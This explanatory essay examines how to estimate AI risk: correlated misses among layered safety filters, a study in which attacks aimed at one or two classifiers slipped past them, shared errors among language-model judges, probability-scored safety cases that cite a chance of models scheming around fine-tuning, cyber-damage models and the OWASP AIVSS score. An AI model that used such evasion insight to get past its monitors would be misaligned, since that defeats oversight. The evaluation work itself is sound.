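Developers often run several filters so that one can catch what another misses. If two filters each miss 10% of harmful messages, multiplying the rates suggests 1% will get past both. This is the same calculation as MYCIN's parallel combination, applied to catch rates: 0.9 + 0.9 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.99. The 1% is right only if the second filter also misses 10% of the harmful messages that the first one missed. If it misses 60% of them, 6% of all harmful messages get past both.

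Filters can overlap like this even if they have no code or training data in common. Suppose 90% of harmful messages are plain and 10% are disguised, and each filter misses 2.5% of the plain ones and 77.5% of the disguised ones. Each then misses 10% overall. Even if the filters' errors are independent within each type of message, the share that both miss is:

0.9 × 0.025² + 0.1 × 0.775² = 0.061

A third filter like the first two would lower this only to 4.7%, not to the 0.1% you would get by multiplying three rates of 10%. An attacker who discovers the disguise can use it in every message, and 60% of those messages would get past two filters.

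False alarms add up instead. If a system blocks any message that at least one filter flags, and the filters raise false alarms independently at rates f₁, f₂ and so on, then:

combined false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…

If the filters may not be independent, their combined false-alarm rate can be anywhere from the largest single rate to the sum of them all. For three filters at 5% each, that is 5% to 15%, and independence gives 14.3%. If two filters each miss 10%, the share that both miss is between 0 and 10%, and independence gives 1%. Assuming independence therefore gives nearly the highest possible false-alarm rate but nearly the lowest possible miss rate.

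Leong tested extra classifiers on 49 inputs that a main classifier scored as safe after an attack designed to fool it. The best extra classifier flagged 46 of them. The best pair, which combined it with a classifier that flagged 37 by itself, flagged 48, and adding a third classifier didn't help. If the two classifiers in that pair had missed inputs independently, they would both have missed about 0.7 of the 49. They both missed one, which is consistent with independence, but one input is very little evidence.

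Each extra classifier was set to flag about 5% of clean inputs, so the third could have added up to five percentage points to the false alarm rate without catching any attacks. To keep the combined rate at 5% however much the false alarms overlapped, a developer would have to lower each classifier's rate to 1.7%, which might also reduce the number of attacks caught.

The attack had also targeted only the main classifier. In a separate test on related models, Leong aimed the attack at two classifiers at once. It got past both on 6 of the 13 prompts that both had originally scored as unsafe. A second filter's measured benefit may therefore disappear once attackers target it too.

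### How often language models make the same mistakes

Many filters and judges are language models, which often learn from similar data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions.

| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer, when both were wrong | Expected from random guessing |
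|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Choosing models from different companies helped only a little. Two models from the same company agreed on their errors more often than two from different companies, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face, after allowing for accuracy and, on Hugging Face, other shared features. More accurate models had more similar errors, so a developer who replaces two mediocre filters with two good ones may get fewer misses, but the remaining misses may overlap more.

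These percentages can't be used directly in the calculation for two filters. They show which wrong answer the models chose when both erred, but a filter judging a harmful message can be wrong only by passing it. The developer needs to know how often both filters err on the same message, which requires running them on the same harmful examples.

An experiment with résumés more closely resembles a set of filters. Kim and colleagues simulated companies that used language models to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 companies had ranked people independently, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would have received no interviews. When each company used a randomly chosen model, about 20% received none. Some of this agreement was probably correct, since an unsuitable applicant should do badly everywhere, and some may have arisen because companies drew the same model. Still, multiplying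 the 20 rejection rates underestimated the share of applicants without interviews by a factor of more than 60.

Shared errors also affect models that grade other models, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. A developer who measures a filter's miss rate with a similar judge may therefore underestimate it.

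### Turning a safety argument into a probability

Filters are only part of the case for releasing a model. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. It divides a broad claim into narrower ones until each can rest on a test result, a document or an expert's judgement. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how much confidence such an argument deserves. They applied Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, to an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks.

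Assurance 2.0 has three stages. The developer first builds an argument in which the lower claims, if true, guarantee the higher ones. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, its evidence or the step between them. Finally, the developer records any remaining doubts and decides whether they are acceptable. Only an argument that has passed the logical checks gets a probability.

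Unlike MYCIN, the method keeps a change in belief separate from a degree of belief. Assessors judge whether evidence is worth citing by how much it changes the probability of the claim, but the calculation uses only the resulting probability. Assurance 2.0 doesn't specify how large the change should be, so assessors still have to choose that threshold.

Barrett and colleagues worked through one part of the cyber argument, the claim that the company would detect a new kind of attack and take the AI offline within seven days. It depends on three narrower claims, to which they gave illustrative probabilities:

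- monitoring detects every new kind of attack within a day: 0.6
- staff update the safety case within five days: 0.9
- the company takes the system offline within one more day: 0.8

The product method assumes the three claims are independent and multiplies their probabilities (0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8), which gives 0.43. The sum-of-doubts method subtracts their chances of failure from 1 (1 − 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.2), which gives 0.3. Barrett and colleagues list independence among the assumptions of both methods, but the sum-of-doubts method doesn't need it, because the chance that at least one claim fails can never exceed the sum of their separate chances of failure. Without assuming independence, the probability that all three claims hold is between 0.3 and 0.6, the probability of the weakest claim. MYCIN's minimum rule for "and" would have given 0.6.

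The full calculation has four more inputs, called side-claims, which state the assumptions behind each step. One is that the three activities follow each other without delay. With these included, the product falls to 0.2 and the sum-of-doubts figure falls below zero, which the method treats as zero. To reach 95% confidence in this small part of the argument, all seven inputs would each need a probability of about 99.3%. An argument with fifty inputs would need 99.9% for each. It is hard to see how anyone could justify 99.9% for a claim about what executives will do in an emergency.

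### When shared causes help and when they hurt

The three claims in the cyber argument are probably not independent. Barrett and colleagues point out that monitoring, updating the safety case and shutting down the system may share a budget and a team. The decision to shut down also depends on what the monitoring found.

Whether this makes the product too high or too low depends on the structure of the argument. Suppose two claims each have a probability of 0.9:

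| What the argument needs | If independent | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| Both claims to be true | 0.81 | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| At least one to be true | 0.99 | 0.90 to 1.00 |

If the same budget cut could defeat both claims, they tend to be true or false together. The product of their probabilities is then too low for an argument that needs both claims, and the 0.99 is too high for an argument that treats one as a backup for the other. The seven-day argument needs every claim, so multiplying is probably cautious. Multiplying the miss rates of layered filters is probably too optimistic, because the filters are backups for one another.

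Barrett and colleagues suggest raising confidence in a claim by supporting it with two sources of evidence that rely on different mechanisms, such as monitoring criminals' online discussions and sharing reports between companies' security teams. This is sensible, but the second source helps only if it finds attacks that the first misses, and somebody has to check that it does.

Both formulas also lower the total for every new claim that carries any doubt, so a developer who states an assumption explicitly gets a lower score than one who leaves it out. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors raise the result by a factor when an argument has many small, well-justified steps. This correction is reasonable, but the factor is another hand-set weight, and an assessor who wants to release the system could easily set it too high.

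### Where the claim probabilities come from

For claims about future events, Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Their fifty experts were copies of one model, GPT-4o-mini, each prompted to play a role such as an economist or a policy analyst. The process stopped once the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final average gave more weight to copies whose answers had changed less between rounds.

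They tested the procedure on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were known, and it was better calibrated than the site's human forecasts. They then used it to estimate the probabilities of the defeaters in the cyber argument. It gave a 67% chance that developers have incentives not to shut a system down, and a 19% chance that models scheme and get around fine-tuning. Over ten runs, each estimate had a standard deviation of between 4 and 7 percentage points.

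That spread shows the procedure is repeatable, but not that 19% is right. Fifty copies of one model resemble the newspapers in Henrion's Chernobyl example, which all repeated the same wire-service story. Giving more weight to copies that don't change their answers rewards stubbornness as well as knowledge. The Metaculus test is useful evidence, but its questions had outcomes that could be checked. There are few past cases of models scheming or companies shutting down their AI systems to check estimates against.

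Graydon and Holloway had criticised such calculations in 2017. According to Barrett and colleagues, they found that people who proposed ways to quantify confidence usually illustrated them with examples instead of testing them in controlled experiments or on historical cases. Some of the methods gave implausible results. They concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone used them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service. MYCIN's certainty factors were at least part of a program that other specialists had graded blind.

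Bloomfield and Rushby expect Assurance 2.0 to escape this criticism because it checks the logic first and calculates cautiously. Neither feature tests whether claims rated at 90% turn out to be true 90% of the time. Bloomfield and Rushby also say the totals mean little as absolute figures and should only be used to compare versions of an argument or find its weak points. Practitioners seem even more doubtful. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases. Thirteen had negative views of quantitative methods, and the only one with a positive view had used belief networks.

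### Belief networks for AI risk

A belief network could include the shared budget as a variable, with an arrow to each activity it affects. Researchers have begun using such networks to estimate harm from AI directly. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine, for attacks ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Each model estimates yearly economic damage using four factors: the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the chance an attack succeeds, and the damage it does.

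In an invented example, 100 groups each attack 10 times a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $1 million of damage per success, for a total of $50 million of damage a year. If AI raised all four factors by half, the total would be about five times as high, since 1.5⁴ = 5.06. Errors multiply too, so experts who overestimated each factor by half would estimate a total about five times the true one.

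Murray and colleagues took most of their figures for attacks without AI from incident data and case studies, and an expert reviewed each model. To estimate the effect of AI, they asked nine cybersecurity experts how each factor in one of the nine attack types would change if an AI could solve tasks of a given difficulty on two hacking benchmarks. To scale this up, they also used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked those answers for implausible values.

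The simulated experts roughly matched the human ones on probabilities, but they often predicted much smaller increases in quantities, such as the number of attackers. They were also less uncertain than the humans, especially about more capable AI, where the humans disagreed most. A developer who used only the simulated experts would get a lower estimate of the risk, with a narrower range around it.

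In seven of the nine models, AI systems available in 2025 increased the expected damage. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions yet. They published the figures partly to show experts where they disagreed with each other, and Victor Yu made the same argument for his scale in 1976. Another weakness is that neither benchmark measures social engineering, so the experts had to extrapolate from hacking tasks to tricking employees.

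The four factors may also depend on one another. Suppose half the groups attack 4 times a year and succeed 2% of the time, while the other half attack 16 times and succeed 8% of the time. Multiplying the averages, 10 attacks and 5%, gives 0.5 successes per group a year, but the true average is 0.68 because the more skilled groups also attack more often. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists copulas among the tools for this problem. A copula is a function that joins separate probability distributions and specifies how their variables vary together. It would let the modeller state the dependence, but somebody would still have to estimate it.

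*The Role of Risk Modeling* treats experts' probabilities as degrees of belief, to be updated as evidence arrives. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) likewise recommends combining expert opinion with historical data, or replacing the data with expert opinion when there is too little. It merges the experts' answers into one probability distribution for each uncertain quantity. However, an average can hide disagreement. If half the experts put a probability at 1% and the other half at 50%, the average is about 25%, which none of them believes.

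These models depend on judgement as much as MYCIN did, but their numbers have clearer meanings. Analysts can compare a yearly number of attacks or a success rate with incident records, at least for attacks that victims report. The effect of AI is harder to check, because nobody can observe how many attacks the same groups would have made without AI.

### A risk score with fixed weights

Companies that need to decide which security flaws to fix first often use a score instead of a model of the harm. OWASP, a software-security organisation, publishes one for AI agents called AIVSS. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to March of that year. It starts from CVSS, a standard score from 0 to 10 for the severity of a software flaw, and adds an uplift for the agent's capabilities:

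uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum covers ten traits, such as autonomy, access to tools and long-term memory. The assessor gives each trait 0, 0.5 or 1. In one of OWASP's examples, an employee plants false material in the documents that a public-relations agent consults, and the agent leaks internal data. The flaw has a CVSS score of 5.8, the factors sum to 7.5, and there is no effective mitigation:

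uplift = 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97 = 3.06

AIVSS = (5.8 + 3.06) × 1 = 8.9

That is High, just below the cutoff of 9.0 for Critical.

| Number | What it means | Who set it | What could show it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score, 5.8 | Severity of the flaw before the uplift | The assessor, using a standard calculator | A second assessor reaching a different score |
| Factor sum, 7.5 | How many risky traits the agent has, and how strongly | The assessor chose the levels; AIVSS weights all ten traits equally | The written criteria for the levels; incident data for the equal weights |
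| Threat multiplier, 0.97 | A working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, but no known attacks | AIVSS | Records of how often such flaws lead to attacks |
| Mitigation factor, 1 (minimum 0.67) | How well the safeguards work | The assessor chose the level; the designers agreed its value | Measured reductions in harm |
| Critical cutoff, 9.0 | Where the top severity band starts | AIVSS copied it from CVSS | Flaws above it doing no more damage than flaws below it |

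The assessor's choices can easily move the score across a cutoff. The example gives the agent 0 for changing identities, and raising that to 0.5 would bring the total to 9.1, which is Critical. The example also gives the agent a full point for self-modification because the agent retrieves the false material, but under the written criteria, only agents that can change their tools or control flow, or generate and run code, should get a full point.

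OWASP rightly warns that the scores only rank flaws, so users should not average them or treat small differences within a band as meaningful. But the formula adds and multiplies the factor levels, which makes sense only if the step from 0 to 0.5 represents the same amount of risk for every factor.

The uplift formula, divided by 10, is MYCIN's parallel combination. The flaw contributes 0.58, the agent's traits contribute 0.75 × 0.97 = 0.73, and the combined score is 0.58 + 0.73 − (0.58 × 0.73) = 0.89. As in MYCIN, the totals cluster towards the top of the scale. In the first six worked examples, CVSS rates two flaws as Critical, while AIVSS rates five as Critical.

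Some evidence also counts twice. OWASP tells assessors to include in the CVSS score any damage the agent could do to other systems through its tools or other agents. The factor sum then adds points for tools and for connections to other agents. In one example, the CVSS score is higher because the agent is connected to internal development tools, and the agent then gets a full point for its connections to the agents in the development pipeline.

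The formula doesn't quite match the theory behind it either. OWASP describes an agent's capabilities as a "force multiplier" for software flaws, but the formula adds them to the flaw's severity. In one illustration, a minor flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1 reaches 7.1. With the same agent, a flaw with a CVSS score of 0 would still get 6.3, whereas multiplying would leave it at 0. The formula therefore can't account for the idea that autonomy matters only if there is something harmful for the agent to do.

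The mitigation factor has the largest effect. Strong safeguards multiply the score by 0.67, so even a flaw that would otherwise score 10 drops to 6.7, which is rated Medium. A safeguard that prevents 99.9% of the harm and one that prevents 80% would get the same reduction if both counted as strong. OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their mitigations work. That could improve the number, but a single factor for all strong safeguards would still not reflect how much they differ or whether they fail together.
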